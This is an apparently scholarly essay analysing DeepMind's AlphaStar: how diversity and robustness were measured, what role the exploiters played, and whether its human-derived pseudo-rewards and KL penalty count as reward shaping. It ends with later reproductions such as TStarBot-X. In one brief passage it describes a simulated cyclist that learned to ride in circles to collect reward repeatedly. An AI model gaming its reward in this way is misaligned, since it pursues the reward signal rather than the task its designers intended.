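In rock-paper-scissors, a player who chooses at random each round has *game-to-game variety*. A group of three players has *population diversity* if one always plays rock, one always plays paper and one always plays scissors, even though each player is predictable. *Robustness* is the ability to cope with varied opponents.

Strategic diversity and robustness don't always occur together. A StarCraft player with only one opening may still be robust if the opening is sound and the player scouts and adapts well, while another player may know ten openings and play them all badly.

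Entropy, a standard measure of unpredictability, makes it possible to separate variety within agents from differences between them. Let S be the strategy used in a randomly chosen league game and A the agent using it. Then

H(S) = H(S | A) + I(S; A)

The left side, H(S), is the unpredictability of strategies across the whole league. H(S | A) is the unpredictability that remains once we know which agent is playing, and I(S; A) is the part due to differences between agents. H(S) is log 3, or 1.10, both for the three specialists and for three players who each choose at random. All of it comes from I(S; A) for the specialists and from H(S | A) for the random players, so counting strategies across the league cannot distinguish the two cases.

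The following table matches the main AlphaStar measurements to the kind of diversity they address.

| Measurement | Kind of diversity |
|---|---|
| Units built by the supervised and final agents over multiple games | Game-to-game variety |
| Average units built by each type of agent during training | Population diversity |
| Rock-paper-scissors loops among frozen players | Population diversity |
| Results against the validation agents | Robustness |
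| Lowest win rate against past versions | Robustness |

### The units that agents built

The most direct evidence on game-to-game variety is a comparison of the units that the supervised and final Protoss agents built over multiple games of self-play. In the caption, Vinyals and colleagues write that the supervised agent can build every unit, but they do not write this about the final agent. The article's text gives no number for how much variety the final agent kept.

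The article also does not specify whether the agents received a z in these games. If the final agent received a new human z each game, the comparison shows how it played when prompted to vary its strategy. On the ladder it played unconditionally, so only unconditional games would show whether the policy that people faced stayed diverse.

Vinyals and colleagues plotted the average number of each unit that the Protoss agents built during league training. The plot covers seventeen kinds of unit, excluding workers, and is scaled so that the most common unit counts as 1. Unlike the main agents, the exploiters moved rapidly through different combinations of units.

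This is good evidence that the exploiters made the population more diverse, but an average can hide how much an agent varies its units between games. Suppose one agent builds 20 Stalkers in half its games and 10 Void Rays, a type of aircraft, in the other half. It averages 10 Stalkers and 5 Void Rays per game, the same as an agent that builds exactly that combination every time.

The main agents' averages could therefore have been stable whether or not the agents stayed diverse. The developers sampled z from human data throughout training. If the mix of sampled games stayed the same, an agent that followed all of the sampled strategies would have fairly stable averages. So would an agent that had settled on one army for every game.

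The changing composition of units is weaker evidence of diversity than Vinyals and colleagues suggest when they conclude that it "indicates a diverse strategic progression". If every agent built Stalkers one week, Void Rays the next and Immortals the week after, the composition would change constantly, but the league would contain only one strategy at any time. The composition would also change this way if the league were cycling through strategies, which the training scheme was supposed to prevent.

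### Loops among the frozen players

The rock-paper-scissors loops are better evidence that different strategies coexisted. If all the players used the same strategy and differed only in skill, the stronger would beat the weaker and there would be no loops, so the three players in a loop must have different strengths and weaknesses.

Of the roughly three million loops, only about 200 involved main agents alone, partly because most of the frozen players were exploiters. The league stored the fortieth copy of a main agent on day 20, so about one every half day. That makes about 88 copies for each race, or 264 main agents among almost 900 players.

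A group of 900 players contains about 121 million possible trios, about 3 million of which consist only of main agents. Each trio can form at most one loop. By this estimate, about one in 40 of the trios with an exploiter formed a loop, compared with one in 15,000 of the trios with only main agents, a rate nearly 400 times lower. For comparison, if a coin toss decided which player in each pair had the clear advantage, a quarter of all trios would form loops.

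Vinyals and colleagues report that newer main agents consistently beat older ones. The Nash distribution, which they recalculated throughout training, fits this pattern, with most of its weight on recent players. Newer agents completely dominated the fortieth copy mentioned above after it had been in the distribution for only five days.

The developers take this as a sign that training did not cycle or regress. It is good evidence of steady progress, but it does not show how varied the main agents were. Loops will be rare if the main agents have mastered many strategies and have no serious weakness, and also if they all play the same way, each a little better than the last.

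### Results against the validation agents

To test robustness, Vinyals and colleagues had the main agents play the seventeen validation agents, each following one hand-picked human strategy. According to the published caption, the plotted value is the proportion of validation agents that beat the main agents in more than 80 of 160 games, and its steady rise shows robustness. This is confusing because, taken literally, the rise means the main agents lost to more and more of the strategies.

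The caption almost certainly has the two sides reversed. The graph's vertical axis is labelled "Validation strategies beaten (%)", and in the main text the researchers write that the main agents performed better against the validation agents as training progressed. Both make sense if the graph shows the percentage of validation agents that the main agents beat. The same caption wording appears in DeepMind's own copy of the article and in the list of figures in Choi's thesis, which reuses the article's captions, so neither is independent evidence that the caption is correct as written.

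On the corrected reading, the main agents learned to beat more of the seventeen strategies. Each additional strategy raises the score by about six percentage points. The margin of victory doesn't affect the score, so 81 wins in 160 games count as much as 160. Chance matters only for close pairings. If there are no draws, a main agent with a 55% chance of winning each game against a validation agent will reach 81 wins 88% of the time, and one with a 45% chance will do so 9% of the time.

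Vinyals and colleagues write that the result shows robustness to "unseen strategies", but it shows robustness only to known human strategies. The main agents had not trained against these particular opponents, but a cannon rush, for example, is common enough in human play that they had probably imitated it in pretraining and received it as a z during reinforcement learning.

The score could also rise without any increase in variety. The article describes no further training for the validation agents once the developers had made them, while the main agents kept improving. A main agent that always used the same opening could beat more of these opponents just by controlling its army better.

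The researchers also cite the main exploiters' declining performance over training as a sign of robustness. The main agents may have had fewer weaknesses left to find, but the main exploiters also had a harder job each time they restarted. They returned to the supervised policy after at most 4 × 10^9 steps, or about a day at the main agents' pace. By the end, they had about a day to find a flaw in opponents that had trained for more than forty days, so flaws that took longer to find and learn to exploit may have remained.

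### Human data in the exploiters

The exploiters' diversity came partly from their repeated resets to the supervised policy. If all agents trained at the same speed, each of the three main exploiters reset at least 44 times in 44 days. Each of the six league exploiters added at least 88 copies to the league and had a 25% chance of resetting after each one, so each reset about 22 times. Together, the exploiters reset roughly 260 times.

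These resets can produce different strategies even though each one returns the exploiter to the same supervised policy. That policy plays many human strategies, each with some probability. After a reset, reinforcement learning increases the frequency of whichever strategy works best against the current league. A week later the league has learned to counter that strategy, so the next reset may lead to a different one. Without resets, an exploiter would have to play worse for a while to move from one strategy to the next, like the agent in the earlier example that knew only ground units.

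If the supervised policy had played only one strategy, the exploiters would have restarted from that strategy at each reset. Some of the league's diversity therefore comes from the variety of strategies in the human replays, even if the exploiters never received a pseudo-reward.

Another experiment shows what the exploiters contributed to the league as a whole. Vinyals and colleagues compared leagues by their *relative population performance*. Let P be a table of the probabilities that each player in league A beats each player in league B. Each league chooses the mixture of its own players that does best when the other league chooses well too. If these mixtures are p and q, the performance of league A is

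pᵀ P q

which is the probability that a player drawn from p beats a player drawn from q. If league A contains only rock, and league B contains rock, paper and scissors, league B will always choose paper and the performance of league A is 0%. If both leagues contain all three, it is 50%.

A league with only main agents scored 6%. Adding main exploiters raised this to 35%, and also adding league exploiters raised it to 62%. The article does not specify the opposing league. These gains are large, but the score reflects strength as well as diversity, since a league with a single unbeatable player would score 100%. The main agents also became stronger when they trained with exploiters, which must account for part of the gain.

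### Human signals without varied opponents

No published experiment removes z and then measures diversity. The ablation of human data measured only Elo, and the measurements of units, loops and validation strategies all come from the full league, with every component present. These results can't show how much variety the pseudo-rewards preserved, or whether the starting policy, the KL penalty and the exploiters would have preserved as much without the pseudo-rewards.

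A different ablation shows that human data was not enough to prevent forgetting. Vinyals and colleagues varied how agents chose their opponents and recorded each agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions, averaged over training.

| Opponents | Elo | Lowest win rate against past versions |
|---|---|---|
| Even mixture of past versions | 1,143 | 69% |
| Prioritized past versions | 1,273 | 70% |
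| Self-play only | 1,519 | 46% |
| Half self-play, half prioritized | 1,540 | 71% |

The last agent appears to be the complete agent from the ablation of human data, since the two have the same rating. If so, the self-play agent probably also had the supervised starting point, the KL penalty and z. The self-play agent's Elo was almost as high as the complete agent's, but its win rate against whichever past version of itself it did worst against averaged only 46%. The human signals encouraged it to keep playing in human ways, but it still needed to train against old opponents to stay able to beat them.

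Researchers could test the pseudo-rewards directly by training two leagues that differ only in whether they use them. They could then have the main agents play many games without human targets, sort the openings into types, and calculate the entropy of each agent's mix of types, which would measure the variety it chooses. To measure the variety each agent is capable of, they could give both agents the same set of human targets and count how many each could still follow and win with.

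### Whether human strategies crowd out new ones

Vinyals and colleagues write that human data ensures that agents continue to explore "a wide variety of relevant modes of play" throughout training. Critics can reasonably object that rewarding human strategies produces agents that know only human strategies.

The objection is weaker against the pseudo-rewards than it first appears. Only the opening in the current z can earn the full reward for matching a build order. An opening that nobody has played never appears as a target, but when this reward is active, the agent has as much reason to avoid an unrequested human opening as an equally distant new one. In games without pseudo-rewards, it has no such reason to avoid either.

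Human targets reduce novelty mainly by taking up games that agents could have used to develop other strategies. Even in those games, an agent can discover new ways to play after the first 20 items, because z leaves so much of the game open. The KL penalty applies to every decision, so it is more likely than the human targets to discourage new ideas.

The developers' claim depends on which strategies count as relevant. Practising human strategies prepares an agent for the ladder, but a new strategy that beats people would be just as relevant, and the human data does little to help an agent find one. The claim also concerns what agents explore during training, which can differ from how they play afterwards. An agent can practise a cannon rush whenever z specifies one but never choose it when it is free to pick its own strategy.

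The agent trained without human data, which was the available alternative, was also much worse because it had hardly any working strategies, human or otherwise. A more informative comparison would start with human data and gradually remove the penalty and the pseudo-rewards once the agents were strong. Go gives some reason to think that agents may not always need human play. Irpan points out that AlphaZero learned without imitation, although DeepMind had first developed AlphaGo with it.

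### What players saw

Professional players described AlphaStar's play as original. In DeepMind's October post, Diego "Kelazhur" Schwimer called its strategies and style "entirely its own" and wondered how thoroughly professionals had explored the game. He attributed this originality to the league, in which agents competed with each other. Komincz was excited that the agent had developed strategies different from human players', though he could still spot weaknesses. In January, Dario "TLO" Wünsch had said the preliminary version showed him strategies he had not thought of.

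These players are experts who would recognize a standard opening immediately, so their comments are good evidence that AlphaStar did more than reproduce familiar human games. But all three advised the project, Wünsch is a co-author of the article, and DeepMind selected the quotations for its own announcements. None of the three players counted new strategies or compared AlphaStar with a version trained without human data.

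Their impressions also differ. Komincz said in January that the agents had a very human style, which surprised him. He was describing an earlier version, and his remark is so short that it is hard to tell whether "human" referred to its plans or just to how it moved its units.

An agent can also be original without being varied, for example if it plays the same strange opening in every game. The LessWrong essay discussed earlier argues that AlphaStar's Zerg agents were predictable because they had come to rely on early attacks, which an opponent who expects them can easily stop. As a result, according to the essay, the Protoss and Terran agents had never practised against a solid Zerg player who aims for the late game, and were weaker against human Zerg players than against players of the other races.

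If this is right, the pseudo-rewards failed to preserve an important part of Zerg play. The mechanism is plausible because an agent learns to counter only what its opponents do. The ladder results allow a rough check of the last claim. The table shows the final agents' wins by the opponent's race, with the corresponding MMR in brackets.

| AlphaStar's race | Against Protoss | Against Terran | Against Zerg |
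|---|---|---|---|
| Protoss | 11 of 14 (6,196) | 4 of 4 (no rating) | 10 of 12 (6,297) |
| Terran | 4 of 8 (5,991) | 4 of 7 (6,209) | 10 of 15 (5,971) |
| Zerg | 8 of 14 (5,755) | 5 of 10 (5,531) | 5 of 6 (6,500) |

The Protoss agent's rating was about 100 points higher against Zerg than against Protoss, which is the opposite of what the essay's argument implies. The Terran agent's rating was lowest against Zerg, but only 20 points below its rating against Protoss. With 12 to 15 games, these ratings have standard errors of roughly 200 points, so the results neither support the claim nor rule out a moderate weakness. They also do not show whether the Zerg agent's attacks were predictable.

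Predictability was hard to notice on the ladder because AlphaStar played anonymously and most opponents had little opportunity to study it. During the midpoint test, AlphaStar lost its anonymity after 50 games, and the researchers stopped the test early. The article does not explain how people identified it. They may have recognized a strategy or noticed unusual habits in how it controlled its units.

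The published replays of the online games allow a better check. The supervised agents played 90 games, the midpoint agents 180 and the final agents 90, all without a z. Anyone can sort the openings and see whether the final agents used fewer than the supervised agents did. Vinyals and colleagues do not report such a count. Thirty games per race would be enough to reveal an agent that nearly always opens the same way, but they would be less informative about rare strategies, because an opening that the agent chooses 5% of the time would have a 21% chance of not appearing at all.

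## Deciding whether these signals are reward shaping

The pseudo-rewards may have given AlphaStar's agents a goal besides winning, and so kept them playing strategies they would otherwise have dropped. Whether that counts as reward shaping depends on the definition. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Lu, Schwartz and Givigi, 2014) uses the term broadly, for rewards a designer adds to improve learning. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) adds the condition that the agent should end up with a policy equivalent to the one it would have learned from the original reward.

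A 1998 experiment shows why that condition matters. Randløv and Alstrøm trained a simulated cyclist to ride to a goal, rewarding it for moving towards the goal but not penalizing it for moving away. The cyclist learned to ride in circles, collecting the reward on every lap.

### The shaping theorem

In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell published a form of added reward that avoids this problem. The designer assigns a number Φ(s), called the potential, to every state s. For a step from state s to state s′, the agent receives the extra reward

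F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor, which is 1 if the designer does not discount rewards. Moving to a state with a higher potential earns a reward, and moving back costs the same amount, so without a discount a full circle earns nothing. Ng, Harada and Russell proved that rewards of this form leave the optimal policies unchanged.

They also proved that any added reward without this form changes the optimal policy in at least one task. It may not do so in every task, so AlphaStar's pseudo-rewards could lack this form and still leave the optimal policy in StarCraft unchanged. To find out, we have to look at their total over a game.

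Grześ calculates this total for a game that ends after N steps. Every potential between the first state and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. If U is the total of the original rewards, the new total is

U_Φ = U + γ^N Φ(s_N) − Φ(s_0)

The starting potential Φ(s_0) is the same whatever the agent does. But the agent's actions affect which final state s_N it reaches, so the final potential can change what it learns.

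In Grześ's example, an agent chooses between two goals. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. If the starting potential is 0 and there is no discount, the agent receives 1,000 for the first goal and 110 for the second, so it learns to prefer the worse one.

In games that end, the theorem therefore also requires the potential to be zero at every ending. Without a discount, any other constant C also works, because it adds the same amount to every game's total reward. With a discount, the added amount would be γ^N C, which depends on the game's length N, so the agent could gain by hurrying or stalling. AlphaStar used no discount, so its potential would only need to have the same value at every ending.

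### Applying the theorem to the build order

Let the potential be minus the edit distance between the agent's build order and the target. AlphaStar's policy received z and the whole history of the game, so this potential is a function of information the agent had. If the developers rewarded each reduction in distance, the reward for a step was

D(s) − D(s′) = Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

which is the form in the theorem with γ = 1.

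The final potential differs between endings, so the total pseudo-reward depends on how the agent played. In the worked example with the extra Gateway, the distance fell from 5 to 2, so the agent ended at potential −2 and earned 5 − 2 = 3. An agent that followed the plan exactly would end at distance 0, with potential 0, and earn 5. One that built none of the five items would end at potential −5 and earn nothing. If following z makes winning less likely, the optimal policy can change.

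The developers could have restored the guarantee by charging each agent at the end for what it had earned.

| Agent's build order | Rewards during the game | Charge at the end | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the target exactly | 5 | −5 | 0 |
| Adds an extra Gateway, as in the example | 3 | −3 | 0 |
| Contains none of the target's items | 0 | 0 | 0 |

But every agent would then receive the same total, so none would have a reason to follow z. The effect on the policy gradient is just as stark. From step t onwards, the pseudo-rewards and the final charge add up to C − Φ(s_t), where C is the potential at every ending. This amount is fixed by what has already happened, so a value function can learn to predict it exactly. With a weight of w on the pseudo-reward, the difference between result and prediction becomes

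[R + w(C − Φ(s_t))] − [V(s_t, z) + w(C − Φ(s_t))] = R − V(s_t, z)

The pseudo-reward no longer appears in the update, so an agent that was giving up aircraft because it won more often with ground units would keep giving them up.

Shaping that satisfies the theorem can still help at the start of training, before the value function has learned to predict it. In Q-learning, which learns a value for each action in each state, this shaping is equivalent to starting the learner with values equal to the potentials, so the potential acts as a hint about which states are promising. Devlin and Kudenko (2011) extend Eric Wiewiora's proof of this equivalence to several agents in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*.

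As a shaping potential, the distance to a sampled build order would be a poor guide to the chance of winning. The game doesn't depend on z, so the best achievable chance of winning from a given position is the same whichever z the agent received. A potential that rates the same position highly under one z and poorly under another must be wrong for at least one of them.

Rewarding the agent once, at the end of the game, does not avoid the problem, because the agent still has the same incentive to follow z. Subtracting the reward afterward would cancel it entirely.

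The same reasoning applies to the cumulative statistics, with Hamming distance in place of edit distance. Although the guarantee fails in both cases, rewarding changes in distance still keeps the agent from collecting the reward repeatedly the way the cyclist did, because the most it can earn from a target is the starting distance.

That benefit would disappear under a third scheme, in which the agent received a penalty proportional to its current distance at every step. Vinyals and colleagues write that the pseudo-rewards "measure" the distances, which could describe this scheme. It is an unlikely choice, though, because an agent stuck at distance 2 with 1,000 steps left would incur 2,000w in penalties by playing on, and might do better to lose the game quickly.

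### The price of following z

The weight w determines how much winning an agent will give up to follow its target. If the agent wins with probability p and there are no draws, its expected reward from the result is

p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

A fall of δ in the probability of winning therefore costs 2δ. If each matched item is worth w, it pays the agent to match one more item as long as 2δ is less than w, or

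δ < w/2

With w = 0.02, an invented value, the agent would sacrifice up to one percentage point of win probability for each item. The next table extends this to a full 20-item build order.

| Weight per item | Largest sacrifice for one item | Largest sacrifice for 20 items |
|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 0.1 percentage points | 2 percentage points |
| 0.02 | 1 percentage point | 20 percentage points |
| 0.1 | 5 percentage points | 100 percentage points |

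In the last row, an agent that follows the target and is certain to lose does exactly as well as one that ignores it completely and is certain to win. Real openings share many items, so the choice between two of them depends only on the items that differ.

These are upper limits, since following z reduces an agent's chance of winning only where the two goals conflict. If two openings are equally good, choosing the one in z doesn't reduce that chance. With a small enough weight, the pseudo-reward would only decide between equally good options, and the agent's best policy would still be one of the best policies for winning.

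But a weight that small would not have changed the agent's strategy. In the earlier example, the agent wins 50% of its games with ground units and 20% with aircraft, so choosing aircraft lowers its expected reward by 0.6. If the two build orders differ by eight items, the weight must exceed 0.6/8 = 0.075 before the agent chooses aircraft. At that weight, a complete build order is worth up to 1.5, three quarters of the difference in reward between winning and losing.

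However, the sacrifice can be temporary. If practice raises the agent's win rate with aircraft to 60%, following z no longer reduces its chance of winning. The pseudo-reward has to outweigh the strategy's disadvantage before practice, while the lasting sacrifice depends on the disadvantage that remains afterwards, which stays large if the strategy is simply bad.

The developers had to choose the weight of the pseudo-rewards well, because it affects how far they shift the optimal policy. The choice matters less with potential-based shaping, since multiplying the potential by ten leaves the optimal policy unchanged. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* (2023) provides some evidence of this from a humanoid robot. Potential-based rewards made training only marginally faster than ordinary shaping rewards, but they were much less sensitive to scale and so easier to tune. AlphaStar's pseudo-rewards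 lacked this protection, and unfortunately the article does not give their weights.

### Private bonuses in a two-player game

AlphaStar's opponents were also learning, so an added reward could change how two agents played against each other. When both play only to win, one agent's reward is always the negative of the other's, which makes the game *zero-sum*. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. In a zero-sum game, a player's expected reward is the same in every Nash equilibrium. Lu and colleagues explain that games that are not zero-sum can have several equilibria with different rewards.

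One agent's pseudo-reward for following z does not reduce the other agent's reward, so both can gain at once. Suppose two agents have targets with slow economic openings, and each earns a bonus of 0.4 for completing its opening. Each can either follow its target or attack early. An early attack beats a slow opening 60% of the time, but the attacker earns no bonus, and the defender earns only 0.1 before the attack arrives. If both make the same choice, each wins half the time.

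| Agent's choice | Opponent's choice | Agent's reward for winning | Agent's reward with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow | Follow | 0 | 0.4 |
| Attack | Follow | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Follow | Attack | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| Attack | Attack | 0 | 0 |

If only winning counts, attacking is better whatever the opponent does. With the bonuses, following is the best reply to an opponent who follows, so both agents can end up following, with neither attacking early because neither would gain by doing so alone.

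The theory behind the league also does not cover agents with private bonuses. Vinyals and colleagues note that the mixture of policies in fictitious self-play converges to a Nash equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games. The mismatch may not matter much in practice, because a neural network trained against a changing league only approximates the theory anyway.

A truce would also have been hard to maintain. Frozen opponents don't learn to cooperate, and the exploiters probably had no pseudo-rewards, which would have left them free to attack any main agent that had stopped preparing for early attacks. The article does not mention truces or any test for them.

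According to its 2018 description of OpenAI Five, OpenAI dealt with this problem in Dota 2 by subtracting the opposing team's average reward from each agent's reward, so that the two teams could not both gain. In AlphaStar, the same correction would have rewarded an agent for disrupting its opponent's build order, whether or not that helped it win.

Potential-based rewards don't need the correction. Devlin and Kudenko prove that these rewards leave the Nash equilibria unchanged, however many agents receive them. Lu and colleagues prove the same when each player has a private potential that is zero at the end of the game. They also show that added rewards of any other form can change the equilibria in some games.

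The guarantee covers which equilibria exist but not which one the agents reach. Devlin and Kudenko showed this with a small game in which two agents share a reward. The first agent can choose a safe route worth 9, or a risky one worth 10 if both agents then choose the same action and −10 if they don't. They ran each setting 100 times.

| Added reward | What the agents learned |
|---|---|
| None | The outcome worth 10 in 72% of cases |
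| Potentials that favour matching actions | The outcome worth 10 in all cases |
| Potentials that favour mismatched actions | The safe outcome worth 9 |
| Ordinary rewards that favour mismatched actions | The outcome worth −10 |

The agents missed the best outcome with misleading potentials but still reached an equilibrium of the original game. With ordinary rewards, they learned to mismatch their actions. This is not an equilibrium, because the first agent could do better by taking the safe route.

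Grześ uses a version of this game to show why the ending matters here too. If the game stops as soon as the agents receive their reward, and the mismatched outcome has a large enough final potential, mismatching becomes an equilibrium. With every other potential at zero, a potential above 20 is enough, since −10 + 20 equals the best original reward of 10. AlphaStar's build-order reward would have the same defect if the developers rewarded each reduction in distance, because the final potential would vary between endings even though the reward had the right form at every step.

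### Learning many tasks with one network

It could be a mistake to judge the pseudo-rewards by whether they change the optimal policy. In *goal-conditioned learning*, a network receives a goal as an input and a reward for reaching it, and the goal varies between attempts. A robot arm might have to move a block to the left of a table on one attempt and to the right on the next. Reaching the goal is the task, so rewarding it doesn't distort the task. On this view, AlphaStar's task in each game was to win while playing the strategy specified by z, so the optimal policy is supposed to change with z.

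This is a good description of the conditional policy, and it explains why the input z matters so much. Suppose 30% of the sampled human games include a Stargate. Building one reduces the Hamming distance in those games and increases it in the other 70%. If an agent could not see z, the average effect of building a Stargate on its reward would be

0.3w − 0.7w = −0.4w

Without z as an input, the agent would learn to avoid Stargates, and for every other entry it would also be pushed towards what most people do. The pseudo-reward would then have encouraged typical play instead of variety. An agent that receives z as input can build a Stargate in exactly the games where z includes one.

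But a goal-conditioned method can still be shaping in the broad sense. Winning was part of every task, and AlphaStar's developers judged the agents by whether they won. They did not need an agent that could perform a cannon rush on request. They trained the agents on many strategies partly to make them better at winning, which is what a designer hopes to achieve with shaping.

The unconditional policy is the strongest support for the goal-conditioned view. In games without z or pseudo-rewards, the agent's only task reward was for winning. If a network could learn each task separately, the pseudo-rewards in other games could not change the best policy for these games, however large their weights. The original goal would then be preserved without potential-based shaping.

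The protection depends on the agent seeing z only when a pseudo-reward was active, which the article suggests but does not state clearly. If the agent always saw z, the games without pseudo-rewards would only reduce how much win probability it was worth giving up, on average, to follow z. At w = 0.02, that amount would fall from one percentage point per item to a quarter of a point.

Hiding z does not fully protect the agent from the pseudo-rewards' influence. One network learned all the tasks, so training on one could change how it performed another. The pseudo-rewards also affected the agent's opponents. In self-play, an agent free to choose its strategy could face a copy following a human strategy, and the best reply to that copy may differ from the best reply to an opponent rewarded only for winning.

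AlphaStar played on the ladder without z, but this is weaker evidence against the shaping label, because designers normally leave out shaping rewards when they test an agent. A test of the cyclist would measure only whether it reached the goal, yet the added reward still taught it to ride in circles. AlphaStar differs in that its developers could remove the input along with the reward and so get a different policy from the network.

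### Human data and handcrafted rewards

One could also argue for treating AlphaStar's pseudo-rewards differently because their targets came from human games. Vinyals and colleagues describe OpenAI Five as trained with "handcrafted rewards" but do not use this term for AlphaStar's rewards.

OpenAI's developers assigned values to events such as kills, so they had to judge how much each event helps a team win. The value of a kill did not depend on a target sampled for that game. AlphaStar's developers did not have to decide whether building a Stargate is good, because the sampled human game determined whether the agent should build one. Building a Stargate could therefore earn a reward in one game and lose one in the next.

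AlphaStar's designers still had to decide what counts as a strategy, which they say took domain knowledge, and they chose the distance measures and the weights. If they had recorded the time of the first attack instead of the build order, the same replays would have produced rewards for quite different behaviour.

AlphaStar's pseudo-rewards therefore combined a handcrafted measure with targets from data. The unit-building incentives in the preliminary version were closer to OpenAI's approach, since they rewarded choices that did not come from a sampled game. Vinyals and colleagues also mention DeepMind's agents for the Capture the Flag mode of the shooting game Quake III, whose pseudo-rewards evolved as a population of agents trained.

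Using human data reduces the risk that a designer will overvalue some event, but it doesn't help satisfy the shaping theorem. The theorem is about how an added reward changes over a game, and the distance to a build order has the same final-value problem whether the build order came from a human player or a programmer invented it.

### The KL penalty as a reward

For the KL penalty, it matters whether we treat it as a reward at all. If the developers had used the reverse KL and subtracted it from the agent's reward at each step, an agent that chose action a would have received, on average,

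β log π_sup(a | s) − β log π_θ(a | s)

The first term is an ordinary reward for choosing actions that are likely under the supervised policy. Over a game, it adds up to β times the log of the probability that the supervised policy would have made all the same choices in the same situations. The second term rewards the agent for being unpredictable.

These terms do not generally cancel, so even a small weight can have a large effect. An action with a human probability of 0.5 costs 0.69β, and one with a human probability of 0.1 costs 2.30β. If an agent makes the less likely choice in all 1,250 decisions of a game, and β is 0.001, it loses an extra

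1,250 × 0.001 × (2.30 − 0.69) = 2.0

which is the difference between winning and losing.

There is one case in which this reward would be harmless. Suppose the supervised policy were an optimal player except for a small, fixed amount of randomness τ, and the opponents stayed the same. For such a player, reinforcement-learning theory gives

τ log π_sup(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here V is the player's value for a state, including some credit for staying unpredictable, and Q is the value after a particular action. Until the last step, Q(s, a) is the average value of V in the next state. If β = τ, the rewards therefore cancel along the game in the same way as potentials and, on average, add up to

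R − V(s_0)

If AlphaStar's supervised policy were optimal, its likely actions would also be good ones, so the penalty for departing from it would not distort the objective. Apart from a constant, the penalty would be a second reward for winning. But the supervised policy was far from optimal and had learned many human mistakes.

In AlphaStar, however, the KL penalty was a term in the loss and apparently not part of the return. It resembled the standard entropy term, which also changes what an agent learns, but which researchers usually call regularization rather than reward shaping. If the developers used the forward KL, the penalty could not be an ordinary reward for the action taken, because it compares the supervised and current policies' probabilities for every possible action.

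The shaping theorem does not apply to a KL penalty, but the concern behind it does, because a KL penalty with a fixed weight can keep an agent from playing the best policy for winning. In the earlier example, the agent continued to expand although attacking would always win. The article describes the penalty as acting continually, so it did not switch off with the pseudo-rewards. The unconditional policy that played on the ladder was therefore subject to the penalty, even though it may have been protected from the pseudo-rewards.

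### Rewards that fade and rewards that stay

A designer can also avoid a permanent change of goal by removing the added reward during training. Bansal and colleagues did this in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (2017), where simulated bodies learned contests such as sumo wrestling. The agents first received frequent rewards for basic skills such as standing and moving. The researchers then reduced, or *annealed*, the weight α on these rewards from 1 to 0, while the weight on the contest's own reward rose:

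reward = α × (reward for basic skills) + (1 − α) × (reward for winning)

Once α reaches zero, the agent learns only from the result of the contest. The early rewards can still affect the final policy, because they influence which skills the agent has when those rewards end and what its opponents have learned. But standing up no longer earns a reward of its own, so the agent gains nothing from it if it would win more often lying down.

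Annealing a reward works well for skills the agent needs in order to win. A wrestler that has learned to stand will keep standing, because it loses if it falls over. Strategic variety in StarCraft is different, because if the developers had annealed the reward for following z, an agent that still won more often with ground units would have started to give up aircraft again. The KL penalty could have slowed this if it was strong enough.

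Vinyals and colleagues wanted to preserve diversity throughout training, and the article does not mention reducing the pseudo-rewards or the KL penalty over time. AlphaStar alternated between games with pseudo-rewards and games without them. Bansal and colleagues first taught their agents basic skills and later let them concentrate on winning, whereas AlphaStar's main agents played both kinds of game throughout the 44 days of training.

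*Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2012) points out that earlier proofs assumed a state's potential stays the same during learning. Changing the weight of a potential-based reward changes that potential. In an undiscounted game, the intermediate potentials still cancel if the weight changes only between games. If it changes during a game, a reward given at the old weight and a penalty given at the new one may not cancel. Switching a pseudo-reward on or off for a whole game would therefore preserve the cancellation, but AlphaStar's problem with unequal final potentials would remain whenever the reward was on.

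### A verdict for each signal

The table applies both definitions to the signals. The narrow definition requires an added reward that leaves the optimal policy for winning unchanged.

| Signal | Shaping in the broad sense? | Shaping in the narrow sense? |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised starting policy | No, it adds no reward | No, although it leaves the goal unchanged |
| Build-order pseudo-reward, policy with z | Yes | No, the total depends on the final edit distance |
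| Cumulative-statistics pseudo-reward, policy with z | Yes | No, the total depends on the final Hamming distance |
| Both pseudo-rewards, policy without z | Yes, as training for other tasks that may help it win | Only in an ideal case, with separate learning for each task and fixed opponents |
| KL penalty as a loss, as in AlphaStar | No, it is regularization | No, and it can change the final policy |
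| KL penalty as a reward | Yes | No, except with special references such as the ideal player above |

The pseudo-rewards can fairly be called "reward shaping" if the term only means added rewards that help an agent learn. But the term can wrongly suggest that they left the agent's goal unchanged. For the policy conditioned on z, they were meant to make the agent play strategies it would not have chosen if it were only trying to win, so "goal-conditioned rewards" is a better description.

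The human-derived signal closest in effect to potential-based shaping is the supervised starting policy, though it involves no reward. In Wiewiora's result, potential-based shaping acts as a better starting point for learning, which AlphaStar got from pretraining. The comparison is loose, because his proof concerns the starting values in Q-learning, while AlphaStar began with a trained policy. In a large neural network that learns against changing opponents, the starting point can also affect where training ends. But unlike a pseudo-reward or a KL penalty, the starting policy gives the agent no continuing incentive to favor human play over winning.

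## Rebuilding the method with less compute and in other games

Few research groups could repeat AlphaStar's training, which ran on 3,072 of Google's specialised processor cores for 44 days. Several groups have since built StarCraft II agents from the published method with much less hardware, and in 2026 a small team used part of it for a fighting game. Their results resolve some questions that DeepMind's article leaves open and show more clearly when the human-derived signals fail.

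### TStarBot-X and its collapse onto two strategies

*TStarBot-X* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) describes a close copy of AlphaStar. The team, at the Chinese technology company Tencent, trained a Zerg agent for 57 days on a single map and only against other Zerg agents. Their network had 20 million parameters, compared with AlphaStar's 139 million. The league as a whole processed training data at about 1/30 of AlphaStar's speed and generated new data at about 1/73.

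The gap was smaller for the main agent, because AlphaStar's league divided its hardware among three races. According to the hardware figures, TStarBot-X's main agent processed about 6,700 steps per second, roughly 1/7 of the 50,000 or so that each of AlphaStar's main agents processed. Each exploiter in TStarBot-X's final league processed about 1,700, or 1/30 of an AlphaStar exploiter's speed.

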